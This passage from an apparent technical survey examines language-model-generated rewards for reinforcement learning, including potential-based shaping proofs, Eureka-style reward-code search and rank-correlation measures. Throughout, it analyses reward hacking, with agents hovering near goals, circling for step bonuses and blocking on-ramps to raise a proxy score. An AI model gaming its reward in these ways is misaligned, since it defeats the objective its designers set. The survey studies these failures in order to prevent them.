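If Φ is 1 in every state, each step adds 0.9·1 − 1 = −0.1. Going forward twice is then worth −0.1 + 0.9·(1 − 0.1) = 0.71 and is still the best policy. The general formula also gives 0.90 − 1 + 0.81 = 0.71.

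The 0.81 should not be there, however, because it is the potential of the final state, which the theorem requires to be zero. Without it, the value would be −0.10. Hounwanou and colleagues say this term vanishes, but that is true only for an endless run. The term did no harm in their test, but it does with the invented potential in the last column below.

| Policy | True value | Φ = 1 everywhere | Φ = −2 in s₂, 0 elsewhere |
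|---|---|---|---|
| Forward twice | 0.90 | 0.71 | −0.72 |
| Forward, then back to s₀, repeatedly | −0.47 | −1.47 | −0.47 |
| Always stay | −1.00 | −2.00 | −1.00 |

With a potential of −2 in the final state, the agent's best policy is to move back and forth between the first two states and never finish. Hounwanou and colleagues also tried an "adversarial" potential many times larger than the rewards, and the best policy did not change. The value they report for that policy, −5.05, is consistent with a potential of 10 in s₀ and 5 in the final state, s₂. A positive final potential makes finishing more attractive, so this test could not have exposed the problem.

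Their prompt never produces negative scores, so in practice the error would instead give the agent a bonus for ending the episode in a high-scoring state, even if it had failed the task. If only success can end an episode, the bonus is mostly harmless.

### When the subgoal changes

The potential depends on the subgoal g as well as the state, and this creates a second gap in the proof. In the published algorithm, the reward for a step is

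r + γ·Φ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g)

with the same subgoal in both terms. The algorithm checks only afterwards whether the agent has completed g. If it has, the next step subtracts the potential of s′ under the new subgoal, although the last step added it under the old one. After t steps, the switch leaves

γ^t·(Φ(s′, old) − Φ(s′, new))

in the return. A completed subgoal should score near 1 and a new one near 0, so the agent in effect collects a bonus of about c for each subgoal it completes. The proof treats the scheduling of subgoals as irrelevant to the cancellation, but it would be so only if the shaping term scored s′ under the new subgoal.

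Such a bonus can change the best policy. Suppose that c = 1 and γ = 0.99, that a reward of 1 lies 20 steps away, and that the plan begins with a needless subgoal that takes 10 extra steps. Going straight to the reward is worth 0.82. The detour reduces the reward's value to 0.74 but adds a subgoal bonus worth 0.90, for a total of 1.64. The agent would learn the detour for any c above about 0.09. Needless subgoals are also common. On 20 small grid tasks, the planning model, Qwen-2.5 with 14 billion parameters, wrote 5.3 subgoals per plan that matched nothing in the reference solution.

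Scoring s′ under the new subgoal would restore the guarantee. But the potential would then fall from about 1 to 0 whenever the agent completed a subgoal, which would penalize the agent for succeeding. Adding the number of completed subgoals to the score removes this drop.

Hounwanou and colleagues have not yet trained an agent with their potential function. Scoring every step would have taken weeks on their hardware, so they switched shaping off in their only training experiment, in which an agent had to fetch a key and open a door. Agents that received subgoals succeeded in 9.3 per cent of episodes, compared with 28.1 per cent for plain PPO. With three runs of 30,000 steps each, the difference could be due to chance. The subgoal agents never advanced beyond the first subgoal, because the keyword check for completion did not match phrases such as "Turn left to face east again".

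### A progress function written by a model

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, provide much more training evidence. In their system, PRM4RL, GPT-4o reads a description of the robot's environment once, before training. It writes a list of subtasks such as "move to object" and "grasp object", a function that works out the current subtask from the state, and a function that measures progress. Overall progress is the number of completed subtasks plus the fraction of the current one. This serves as Φ, and the agent receives

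γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s) + a bonus if s′ meets the success condition

The policy also receives an embedding of the current subtask's name. Training needs no further calls to the language model.

Zhang, Gao and colleagues tested PRM4RL on 15 simulated robot-arm tasks from two collections, Meta-World and ManiSkill, with five training runs per method. They compared it with ELLM, Text2Reward (a system in which a language model writes the whole reward function) and the dense rewards experts wrote for the tasks. PRM4RL learned faster and succeeded more often than the other methods on nearly all the tasks. On two hard tasks, taking an object out of a hole and standing a peg upright, it succeeded almost every time, while the other methods succeeded in less than 15 per cent of attempts.

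The comparison with ELLM is weaker than the other two because ELLM was built for text descriptions, and Zhang, Gao and colleagues rebuilt it without captions and rewarded it only for completing subtasks. The expert rewards are a stronger baseline. When the agent kept the subtask names but trained on the expert reward, performance clearly dropped, so the shaped reward accounts for much of the gain.

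They also trained agents with the progress value itself as the reward. Success rose at first and then declined, while the reward kept rising. The paper includes an example of GPT-4o's code that would cause this pattern. The task is to move an object to a target, and the code sets progress between 2 and 3 while the object approaches but to 1 once it arrives. An agent can therefore get more reward by hovering near the target, at 2.8 per step for example, than by finishing, at 1 per step.

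The same faulty function does not cause this problem when it is used as a potential. At γ = 0.99, hovering at 2.8 gives a shaping reward of −0.028 per step, for a discounted total of −2.8 over an endless run. Finishing gives −1.81 immediately and −0.01 on each later step, for the same discounted total. The success bonus alone therefore determines which behavior is better, as the theorem implies.

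### Potentials from comparisons of images

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) learns a potential from camera images. Every 4,000 steps, a small vision-language model compares 20 pairs of images against a one-line goal, such as "Open a drawer", and picks the image in each pair that is closer to the goal. A network trained on these choices scores each image, much as in *Motif*. The method maps the score to the range from 0 to 0.9 and sets it to zero at the end of an episode. Because the score stays below the reward of 1 for reaching the goal, the step that reaches the goal always has a positive total reward.

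They compared this method with RL-VLM-F, an existing method that learns its score in the same way but uses it directly as a reward. With both methods, the agent also received the simulator's success reward. The table compares each method with an agent that received only the success reward.

| Task | Correct choices | Score as potential | Score as direct reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open microwave | 75% | better | better |
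| Turn burner knob | 70% | better | interfered with learning |
| Flip light switch | 60% | better | interfered with learning |
| Press button | 59% | better | interfered with learning |
| Open window | 55% | better | better |
| Open door | 49% | slightly better | worse |
| Open drawer | 48% | slightly better | worse |

Always choosing the same image position would give the right answer 49.5 per cent of the time, so the model was no use on the last two tasks. In the Meta-World tasks (the last four), it chose the second image at least 80 per cent of the time, whichever order the images were in. Even so, agents given a potential never did worse than agents given only the success reward. In the button task, they learned faster than agents given a hand-engineered dense reward.

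For the door task, Müller and Kudenko also replaced the model with labels of known accuracy and trained 20 agents at each accuracy level. When every label was wrong, the agents started more slowly than those with only the success reward but ended up ahead of them. Müller and Kudenko suspect that any potential makes the agent explore more widely. Beating a success-only reward is therefore weak evidence that the model understood the images. A potential with random labels is a better baseline, and agents began to outperform it when about 60 per cent of labels were correct.

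### Scores without the guarantee

Adding a plain cosine similarity to a reward can change the best policy. Suppose the agent earns 1 for finishing a task, which ends the episode, and the state just before the finish has a similarity of 0.9. At γ = 0.99, waiting there forever earns 90, so the agent does better by never finishing. The theorem does not cover the pendulum and fluid experiments, because similarity was their only reward.

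The theorem doesn't cover Reward-Zero either, although Zhang and colleagues call its score a potential. One version adds the score itself at each step. The other adds the change in the score without the discount factor, which leaves (1 − γ)·Φ in the return for every state visited, or 1 per cent of the score at γ = 0.99. The completion bonus is more harmful in principle, because the agent receives it again on every step it spends near the goal. The bonus also grows when the score has just risen and doesn't shrink when it falls, so an agent could collect extra reward by repeatedly backing away and returning, as in the bicycle example.

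Giving a bonus only once per goal in each episode, as ELLM does, prevents this accumulation. But *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that a one-time bonus can still change which behaviour is best, for example by making a detour worthwhile.

In *World Potential Model*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) deliberately give up the guarantee that the best policy stays the same. They train language-model agents on household chores and science tasks in text form. A frozen model rates each situation's progress through a series of milestones from 0 to 1, and this rating serves as Φ. The shaping term uses γ, but the return discounts later steps by γρ, with ρ between 0 and 1, so the intermediate scores no longer cancel and the agent earns more if it makes progress early. In all six comparisons, success rates were 3 to 8 percentage points higher than with training on outcomes alone. However,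 the new method also gave each step its own credit, while outcome-only training gave every step in an episode the same credit, so the comparisons don't isolate the effect of the uncancelled scores.

Rewards can work without a guarantee that they preserve the best policy. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful robot learning has relied on such rewards. But they need tuning by hand, and a language score is meant to save that work.

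### How a bad potential slows learning

The theorem concerns the best policy, not how long an agent takes to find it. Wiewiora showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003) that, for several standard algorithms, an agent with shaping makes the same updates as an agent without it whose initial estimates of future reward are higher by the potential Φ. The potential therefore acts as a first guess, which experience later corrects. A poor guess takes time to correct, and Hounwanou and colleagues concede that a bad Φ can slow learning without limit.

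GPT-4o's printed progress function is an example of a very bad guess. While the gripper approaches an object that hasn't moved, the code divides a distance by itself, so progress stays at zero. Once the gripper lifts the object, the code divides the remaining distance to the target by the distance the object has travelled. For an object 1 centimetre from its starting point and 30 centimetres from the target, progress comes out at −27. So the agent would receive a penalty of about 28 for picking the object up, which is the step it most needs to learn. The penalty doesn't change the best policy, but an agent might take a very long time to try that step often enough.

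Even an accurate potential can send the wrong signal if its values are high. Müller and Kudenko's 2025 paper shows that an improvement δ earns a positive shaping reward only if

δ > ((1 − γ)/γ)·Φ(s)

Cosine similarities may lie in a narrow band well above zero, where discounting can outweigh a small improvement. At a similarity of 0.900 and γ = 0.99, the similarity has to rise by more than 0.009 to earn a positive shaping reward. A rise to 0.905 gives 0.99·0.905 − 0.900 = −0.004, so the agent is penalized for making progress. Subtracting 0.9 from every potential except the terminal state's, which stays at zero, turns this penalty into a gain of 0.005 and keeps the other states in the same order.

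The choice of offset can determine whether training succeeds. Müller and Kudenko gave agents in a grid world a potential based on the exact distance to the goal. When the only reward was 1 at the goal, agents found the best route within 250,000 steps only if the offset fitted their initial estimates. When each step gave a reward of −1, the best offset made all potentials strongly negative. The potential then jumped to zero at the end of an episode, which gave the agent a large reward even if time had run out. Some agents kept returning to a place where an earlier episode had timed out and did not learn the route before training ended.

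### When there is no other reward

If the original reward is zero everywhere, every policy has a return of zero without shaping and −Φ(s₀) with it. A pendulum that hangs still would then earn the same return as one that balances. Wrong scores are harmless because shaping doesn't change which policy is best, but for the same reason even accurate scores can't define a task. Müller and Kudenko (2025) explain that the incentive to end in the goal state has to come from the original reward.

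Potential-based shaping therefore lets a language score aid learning safely, but it does not make the score a safe replacement for the objective. In PRM4RL and in the image-based method, the simulator supplied the objective by checking success. In the example prompt for PRM4RL, an object counts as delivered when it is within 0.07 units of its target, a numerical condition written by a person. The theorem applies equally to a faulty objective, so shaping the score of OpenAI's boat race would leave circling in the lagoon as good a policy as before.

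The method is most useful where success is easy to check but hard to reach by chance, as with opening a drawer. One threshold defines that task, and the language score replaces the helper terms that an engineer would otherwise write and tune. The method helps less in the drag task because −|C_P| already rewards every small improvement. Polite negotiation has no formula for success, so a judge's opinion would have to be the objective, and the theorem would not keep the judge's mistakes from changing the best policy.

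## Having the language model write the reward function as code

GPT-4o's progress function in PRM4RL is a small example of a more common practice, in which a language model turns a goal stated in words into reward code before training starts. The agent then never has to wait for a language model, which makes generated code the main alternative to semantic rewards.

### Generating, training, diagnosing and revising

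Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, set the pattern that many later systems follow. They gave GPT-4 a short task description and the parts of the simulator's source code that define the state and action variables. Their search then repeats four steps:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 candidate reward functions.
2. PPO trains a separate agent on each.
3. A fitness function, written by a person, scores each trained agent on the real task.
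4. GPT-4 receives the best candidate, its fitness, and the value of every reward term at several points in training, and writes 16 new versions.

Each search produces 80 candidate reward functions over five rounds. Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, so finding each final reward function took up to 400 training runs.

The record of each term's values during training matters because a fitness score alone does not show why a reward function failed. If one term stays flat throughout training, GPT-4 can rescale or replace it. When Ma and colleagues withheld this record, the average score on nine tasks fell by 28.6 per cent. Two rounds of 16 candidates also did better than 32 candidates written at once, so the gain from revision did not come only from extra attempts.

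In one printed example, a robot hand has to turn an object to a target orientation. The first version added the distance between the object and the nearest fingertip to the reward, so the agent earned more by moving its fingers away. A revision corrected this, and the last version is

r = 0.5·exp(−30·e) + 0.3·exp(−10·d) − 0.2·p

where e is the orientation error, d the distance to the nearest fingertip and p a penalty for turning the object too fast. The penalty still contains a mistake. It is zero up to a speed ω of 0.5, and exp(−5·(ω − 0.5)) above that. It therefore jumps to 1 just above the limit and then shrinks, to 0.08 at a speed of 1.0 and 0.007 at 1.5, so turning the object much too fast costs almost nothing. The search need not ever correct this, because it selects for fitness, and an agent can succeed despite a faulty term.

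The basic loop is still in use. *R²E* (2026) also generates 16 candidates in each of five rounds, and it assigns roles such as "Explorer" and "Guardian" to the newer model Qwen3-Max.

### Results against human-written rewards on 29 tasks

The 29 tasks cover ten simulated robots, including walking machines, a quadcopter and pairs of robot hands. Reinforcement-learning researchers had written a reward for each task. Ma and colleagues report that Eureka outperformed these experts on 83 per cent of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52 per cent. Some of these wins may be ties, because 83 per cent of 29 is 24, which is also the number of tasks on which they say Eureka did at least as well as the experts (all nine in one collection and 15 of 20 in the other).

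The PPO settings had been tuned for the experts' rewards, but Eureka had a larger advantage because it chose its reward from hundreds of training runs, using the same fitness function that later decided the comparison. Experts might also have improved with that many attempts. On several of the two-handed tasks, starting Eureka's search from the human reward gave better results than either the human reward or Eureka alone. Ma and colleagues suspect that people know which variables matter but are less skilled at combining them into a reward.

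Most of the generated rewards correlated only weakly with the human ones. In a few cases the correlation was negative, yet the agent performed much better than one trained on the human reward. A reward can therefore train a good agent even if it doesn't rank states the way an expert's formula does.

### The argument for stating goals in words

Su and colleagues rely heavily on Eureka in arguing for the end of reward engineering. They write about teams of agents, where the designer must also decide which agent deserves credit for a joint success. They see three advantages in stating goals in words.

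Language preserves intent. "Collaborate efficiently" implies little duplicated effort, a sensible division of work, smooth handovers and recovery from mistakes. A weighted sum of completed tasks and collisions leaves out most of this. The same instruction can also be used for two robots or twenty, while hand-tuned weights might need changing when the number of robots changes.

Rewards written by a language model are also easier to adapt. If a robot learns to collect a grasping reward by touching objects repeatedly without lifting them, a person may need days or weeks to diagnose the problem and retrain the robot. A language model could compare the behaviour with the stated goal and revise the reward on its own. Finally, people who cannot program can read, question and approve a goal written in words.

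These are good reasons to let people write goals in words, but the evidence on control comes from generated code. Su and colleagues cite Eureka, Text2Reward and CARD, which also has a language model evaluate the agent's behaviour. All three systems generate programs and train agents on the numbers those programs return. Their results do not show that a language-based score at every step would work, and Su and colleagues say that calling a model at every step is prohibitively expensive.

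Writing the reward as code also weakens the argument about intent, because the model still has to translate the goal into terms and weights. A manager who approves the sentence stating the goal has not checked those weights. Su and colleagues describe Eureka as working from source code and a task description alone, but Eureka also uses a human-written fitness function.

Their own experiments are so far only proposals. One would ask 60 people to predict an agent's behaviour, either from two sentences or from about 20 lines of code. This would be useful because it measures whether their predictions are correct, and even a clear sentence could mislead them if the code behind it did something else.

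### Reward flooding and misread interfaces

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* examines what goes wrong in generated rewards. Wang, Tang and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, write rewards for MiniGrid, a collection of grid worlds. In MiniGrid's DoorKey task, the agent must find a key, open a door and reach a goal, but the game gives a reward only for reaching the goal.

One common failure was reward flooding, in which small rewards at every step add up to more than the reward for completing the task. One function gave 0.02 for each step forward. With a discount factor of 0.99, walking forward throughout a long episode yields a return of up to 0.02/(1 − 0.99) = 2, while reaching the goal yields at most 1. The agent walked in circles and succeeded about 5 per cent of the time. Potential-based shaping rules out such a bonus, but the language model was not restricted to that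 form.

Some generated reward functions also used the simulator's interface incorrectly. In MiniGrid, action 0 means "turn left" and action 2 means "move forward", but some functions treated these numbers as directions. Others used information that the simulator did not provide.

To repair such errors, Wang and colleagues trained an agent on each draft for 500 episodes and used a program to check the results. If the average reward was above 0.5 but the success rate was below 20 per cent, the program warned the model of possible reward hacking. If the average reward was below 0.1 and the success rate was below 10 per cent, it warned that the added rewards might be too weak. The model could revise the code up to three times before a new agent trained on it for 3,000 episodes.

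In one run, the first draft of the reward function gave a reward of 0.01 for every step the agent held the key, and the agent succeeded 29 per cent of the time in the short test. After two revisions, the success rate was 78 per cent, and the agent trained on the final code reached 99 per cent.

The table gives average success rates over ten training runs.

| Task | Game reward only | First draft | Revised code | Hand-engineered reward |
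|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

The revised code nearly matched the hand-engineered reward on DoorKey and far exceeded it on KeyCorridor. But the hand-engineered reward for KeyCorridor did no better than the model's first draft, so it was a weak baseline. On LavaGap and FourRooms, agents did best with no added reward.

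### How much did the diagnosis contribute?

Much of the improvement probably came from better instructions. The prompt for revisions included a fixed list of common mistakes that the prompt for first drafts lacked. When Wang and colleagues kept this list and the test results but removed the specific warnings, success was still 87.6 per cent on DoorKey and 70.7 per cent on KeyCorridor. With the test results alone, it was 68.6 and 11.5 per cent.

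They then made the comparison fairer by giving the first drafts the same list and a complete description of the interface, and the interface errors disappeared. Across three language models and two tasks, the effect of revision ranged from a loss of 5.6 percentage points to a gain of 15.7, and none of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. On DoorKey, first drafts by DeepSeek V4 Pro already succeeded 99.5 per cent of the time.

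The 86.7 per cent on KeyCorridor also looks lucky. The paper's five smaller reruns of the default procedure, with three to five training runs each, have averages ranging from 35 to 71 per cent.

A simpler search generated two candidate functions, revised them using only the test results, and kept the best one. With the same number of model calls and training episodes, it reached 98.4 per cent on DoorKey and 61.7 per cent on KeyCorridor, compared with 94.6 and 46.5 per cent for the diagnostic method. These differences could be due to chance, but they give no reason to prefer the diagnostic warnings.

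The warnings did harm in the locomotion tasks. Hopper and HalfCheetah are simulated robots that earn reward for moving forward, and their tasks don't define success. The recorded success rate was therefore always zero while the reward was high, so the program warned of reward hacking in every round. In response, the model removed reward terms that had been helping.

Wang and colleagues replaced this check with a test of whether the return is rising or falling. On Hopper, the revised code still gave a return of only 472, while an agent trained for the same total of 1,600 episodes on the simulator's own reward reached 882.

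Another of their experiments helps explain why revision worked so differently on these tasks. They trained agents on five generated functions per task, with five random seeds for each function. The choice of function accounted for an estimated 96 per cent of the variation in results on DoorKey but only 7 per cent on Hopper, so rewriting the function can't help much on Hopper. Both estimates are rough because each task had only 25 runs.

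### When the average candidate fails

Eureka needs a person to define success in numbers. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) tried to remove this requirement in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*. Their system, LEARN-Opt, reads a description of the machine and its goal instead of the source code. The language model writes the performance measures as well as the reward. It does this three times, producing three evaluators that vote on the best candidate reward.

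Cardenoso and Caarls ran LEARN-Opt and Eureka ten times on each of five tasks, using the small model GPT-4.1 nano. They then trained agents on each final reward function with four new random seeds.

| Task and measure | Original reward | Eureka, average | LEARN-Opt, average | Eureka, best of ten | LEARN-Opt, best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart, squared angle error × 1,000 (lower is better) | 4.80 | 5.02 | 5.59 | 4.52 | 3.40 |
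| Quadcopter, distance from target (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Four-legged "ant", speed | 7.04 | 5.55 | 5.30 | 7.82 | 8.07 |
| Humanoid, speed | 5.79 | 3.99 | 4.46 | 5.90 | 5.42 |
| Cabinet, share of steps with drawer open | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.52 |

On average, both systems did worse than the original reward on all five tasks. For each system, the best of ten beat the original on four tasks, though sometimes by less than the spread between seeds. An engineer who runs such a search once should therefore expect a worse reward than the original.

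The best-of-ten columns also favor LEARN-Opt, because Cardenoso and Caarls picked each winner by the test scores in the table, while the original reward had only one attempt. They made that choice using human-written measures. LEARN-Opt can search without such measures, but the experiment does not show that it could also choose the best of its ten results without them. Using human-written measures during the search, instead of the system's own, also raised the ant's average speed from 5.30 to 7.01 and reduced the quadcopter's average distance from its target from 0.75 to 0.46.

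### Searching more widely

Eureka continues only from the best candidate of each round, so it discards a weak function even if it contains one good idea. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps every candidate in a tree, where each revision forms a new branch. The search favors branches that have high scores or have rarely been tried. The language model then writes a new function by changing the structure or weights, borrowing terms from high-scoring functions, reviewing the branch's history, or deliberately trying a different design.

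The RF-Agent paper compares methods on 17 robot tasks, giving each method the same number of candidate reward functions. On seven of the tasks, with GPT-4o as the language model, RF-Agent averaged 2.68 and Eureka 2.00. On this scale, 0 is the score of an agent trained directly on the task's own performance measure, and 1 is the score of an agent trained on the human-written reward.

One task, opening a cabinet, accounts for most of RF-Agent's lead. Training with the human-written reward scored 0.11 on it, and training with the performance measure alone scored 0.04. Dividing by this small difference gives RF-Agent a normalised score of 10.7. Without the cabinet task, RF-Agent averages 1.34 and Eureka 1.19. The lead is more convincing with the weaker GPT-4o mini, at 1.25 to 0.83 without the cabinet task. RF-Agent also did best overall on the other ten tasks, which used pairs of robot hands.

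RF-Agent's advantage over Eureka depends on the test conditions, and a later comparison reversed it. In *Beyond Scripted Search*, Li, Tan and Wang (2026) gave six methods up to 128 candidates each on ten two-handed tasks. Eureka's average success rate was 79 per cent, RF-Agent's was 71 per cent, and that of their own system, ARBO, was 92 per cent. RF-Agent had four times as many candidates in its original two-handed tests and used a different language model, which may explain the reversal.

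ARBO keeps the code, training curves and error messages of every candidate reward function, and the language model selects which of them to consult. In the tree searches that Li and colleagues examined, 77 per cent of candidates neither improved on the best so far nor appeared in a later prompt. This wastes a lot of computing time, because every candidate requires a full training run, which often takes hours.

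### Code compared with semantic rewards

Code is better for goals that depend on measured numbers, because a formula such as −|C_P| has none of the plateaus that the sentences about drag produced. Code can still reward the wrong thing, as the speed penalty in Eureka's example shows, but the error is then in the formula rather than in the comparison of numbers.

An engineer can find such an error by reading the program, then correct it. *EvoNav* (2026), a system for robot navigation, uses Python functions partly because they make each component of the reward explicit. With a semantic reward, the engineer can only adjust the wording, the scores or the encoder.

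Su and colleagues put the time to evaluate a simple reward function written as code at microseconds. Searching for a good function takes much longer, and Li and colleagues put it at hundreds of hours of training for robot tasks. The language model calls add little expense, as Wang and colleagues estimate that the 466 calls in their three-model comparison cost less than 10 dollars. A fast image-based score such as Reward-Zero's adds little time to a single training run, so a semantic reward that works at the first attempt can take less time overall than a search for good code. That advantage disappears if the engineer has to train an agent for each of many goal sentences, or if a simple task needs only one generated function.

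A reward function written as code also needs variables. The function for the robot hand uses the positions of the fingertips and the object, which a simulator provides but a real robot may have to estimate from a camera. An image-based score does not need these positions. This is no advantage in the pendulum and fluid tasks, because their describers already received the numbers that a program would need.

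The case for semantic rewards is strongest when no formula captures the goal, as with polite negotiation. But a search for reward code needs some way to measure which candidates are better. Li and colleagues concede that a robot can score highly while moving unnaturally, and that ARBO's text records would not show this.

Reward code can still serve such goals if someone watches the result. To teach a simulated humanoid to run, Ma and colleagues had a person describe what the robot should do differently, and GPT-4 revised the code. The new gait was slightly slower than the one from Eureka's best automatic reward, but a large majority of 20 users preferred it. A vision-language model could replace the person, as in RDA, which Li and colleagues describe as judging recordings of the agent's behaviour. The model could then judge each recording instead of each step, so even a slow model would be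 practical. But the search could still settle on reward code that exploits the model's mistakes.

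## Comparing the cases: what correlation with a physical objective shows

The cases differ in what scores the state and in how much of a numerical objective remains in the system. The table gives the absolute value of τ.

| Case | State description | Scorer | Remaining numerical objective | Agreement | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, Liang and colleagues | Template | Sentence encoder | Angle and speed, in the describer | Mean τ 0.60 | −129, against −178 with the formula |
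| Drag, same paper | Template | Sentence encoder | Drag, in the describer | Mean τ 0.82 | −38, against −35 |
| Burgers, same paper | Template | Sentence encoder | Norm, in the describer | Mean τ 0.61 | −42, against −31 |
| Games, Kwon and colleagues | Text of the episode | GPT-3, yes or no | Exact rule, for checking only | 61–91% of labels correct | 80–90%, against 84–100% with the rule |
| Four domains, Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues | Raw observations | Language model's preferences | None | Correlation with estimated future return | 89.9, against 86.3 with human-designed rewards |
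| LEARN, Goyal and colleagues | Action frequencies | Trained network | Game's reward | ρ between action frequency and score | 1,529 successes, against 903 without the score |
| Humanoid poses, Rocamonde and colleagues | Camera image | CLIP | None | Distance from human labels | Five of eight poses learned reliably |
| Reward-Zero | Camera image | CLIP | Hand-made reward | Score rose on 13 of 18 steps | Faster learning on one task |
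| Learned potential, Müller and Kudenko | Camera image | Vision-language model's choices | Success reward | 48–75% of choices correct | Never worse than the success reward alone |
| Eureka, Ma and colleagues | Simulator variables | Code by GPT-4 | Human-written fitness function | Correlation with human reward, mostly weak | At least equal to experts' rewards on 24 of 29 tasks |

The last two columns show little relation to each other. The pendulum and Burgers rewards have almost the same mean τ, yet one agent beat its numerically rewarded counterpart and the other did a third worse than its counterpart. Eureka's rewards mostly didn't match the experts' formulas but still trained good agents. In Müller and Kudenko's door and drawer tasks, choices no better than guessing did no harm because the success reward still defined the goal. The measures also differ from row to row, so they can't be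 used to rank the methods.

### One wrong state in a hundred

Number 100 states from 1 (best) to 100 (worst). Suppose a semantic reward puts them in exactly this order, except that it scores state 100 highest. State 100 is then in the wrong order with each of the other 99, and the remaining 4,851 pairs are right:

τ = (4,851 − 99) / 4,950 = 0.96

The other 99 states each drop one place and state 100 rises 99 places, so the squared rank differences sum to 99 + 99² = 9,900:

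ρ = 1 − 6·9,900 / (100·9,999) = 0.94

This τ is higher than any in the table. But an agent that can reach state 100 and stay there maximises its reward by doing so, even though state 100 is the worst state.

The mistake is harder to see when more states are tested, because with n states it gives τ = 1 − 4/n, which is 0.999996 for the pendulum's million or so sentences. A reward that scores the best state highest and orders the other 99 at random has an expected τ of only 0.02. An agent might take a very long time to learn from this reward, but the best policy under it is still the right one if the agent can stay in the best state and future rewards are weighted heavily enough. Rank correlation averages over all pairs of states, but the best policy depends heavily on the few states with the highest scores.

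### Correlation before and after training

For their plotted run, Liang and colleagues measured the pendulum correlation only on states that a trained agent visited. If a hanging position scored even higher but the agent never found it in training, τ would be the same. An agent trained for longer or with another random seed might find it.

Measuring the correlation before training has the opposite problem, because training changes which states the agent visits. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) studied rewards that correlate with the true reward over the states and actions of a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. In its traffic simulator, average speed correlated with short commutes. Agents trained to raise the average speed blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed freely while cars on the ramps stood still. The true reward fell from −2,280 under the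 base policy to −57,380. It also fell below the base policy's level in the other four environments, including blood-glucose control and a language model trained on human preferences.

Agents can exploit a written reward even when its correlation with the true reward stays high throughout training. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* compared the two rewards over 30 runs each of early and fully trained agents. The correlation was lower for the trained agents, which were exploiting the written reward, but it was still high. It was negative in only one of the four environments.

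A correlation does limit the damage if the new policy stays close to the old one. Laidlaw and colleagues proved a lower bound on the change in true reward, and Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derived a related one:

g ≥ r·p − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − p²)

Here g is the change in average true reward and p is the change in average score, both relative to the base policy and in units of its standard deviations. r is the Pearson correlation between score and true reward under the base policy. χ² measures how differently the two policies divide their time among states, and is 0 if there is no difference. The bound holds only if the new policy stays within the states that the base policy visits, because the correlation doesn't limit how bad the true reward can be in other states.

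The 100-state example shows how little protection this gives. If the base policy visits all the states equally often and the rewards are evenly spaced, then r = 0.94, and an agent that stays in the top-scoring state has p = 1.71 and χ² = 99. The bound is then −1.71, which equals the true reward of state 100, so no true reward with the same correlation, mean and spread could leave this agent worse off. The bound rules out any loss only if r exceeds 0.985, or 0.9999985 with a million equally common states.

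Both papers respond by penalising the agent for departing from the base policy. In the glucose task, the best version of Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty raised the true reward from −72,600 to −47,600, close to the −43,400 of an agent trained on the true reward. Liu and colleagues train their agents against the worst true reward that the correlation allows, and these agents did better in the worst case. The penalty suits a plant that already has an acceptable controller, but a pendulum agent that starts with random torques has no such policy to stay close to.

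### The size of differences and sums over time

A semantic reward can rank every state correctly and still score the worse controller higher. Suppose drag coefficients of 0, 0.3 and 0.8 score 1.00, 0.80 and 0.70, so that τ = 1. One controller holds the drag at 0.3, and another alternates evenly between 0 and 0.8. The first has the lower average drag (0.3 against 0.4), but the second has the higher average score (0.85 against 0.80).

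The size of the differences in reward also affects how fast an agent learns. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves, for language models trained on a learned reward, that both the learned and the true reward rise slowly if the learned reward varies little over the initial policy's outputs. A more accurate reward can therefore lead to slower learning, and a reward that suits one starting policy may not suit another. The proof doesn't cover PPO applied to fluid control, but a plateau in the reward creates the same difficulty there.

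Ranking whole runs takes care of the sums. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, ask a person which of two runs is better and check whether the discounted returns agree. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is a version of Kendall's τ that allows for ties:

TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)·(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the person's judgments and the reward put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's judgment. A single comparison of the two drag controllers would show that the scores above are faulty. The method needs no true reward function, so it could also test a reward for polite negotiation. In endless tasks, potential-based shaping leaves the coefficient unchanged if all runs share the same distribution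 of starting states.

Eleven practitioners tried the coefficient on the grid world where the agent must drink before it can eat, the task that many experts in Booth and colleagues' survey had failed. They chose reward functions that trained good agents 41 per cent more often with the coefficient than without it. The sample was small, but the improvement was statistically significant. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) extends the idea from tuning rewards to learning them. The coefficient still covers only the runs that people have compared, so it would miss state 100 if none of those runs went there.

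### EPIC: comparing reward functions without training

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced EPIC, a distance between two reward functions that requires no trained policy. It first removes any potential-based shaping, which would make equivalent rewards look different:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γ·R(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γ·R(S, A, S′)]

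The capital letters inside the brackets stand for randomly drawn states and actions, and E is the average over them. EPIC then computes the Pearson correlation ρ_P between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions, called the coverage distribution, and converts this correlation to D = √(1 − ρ_P)/√2, as Shen and colleagues did for their judges.

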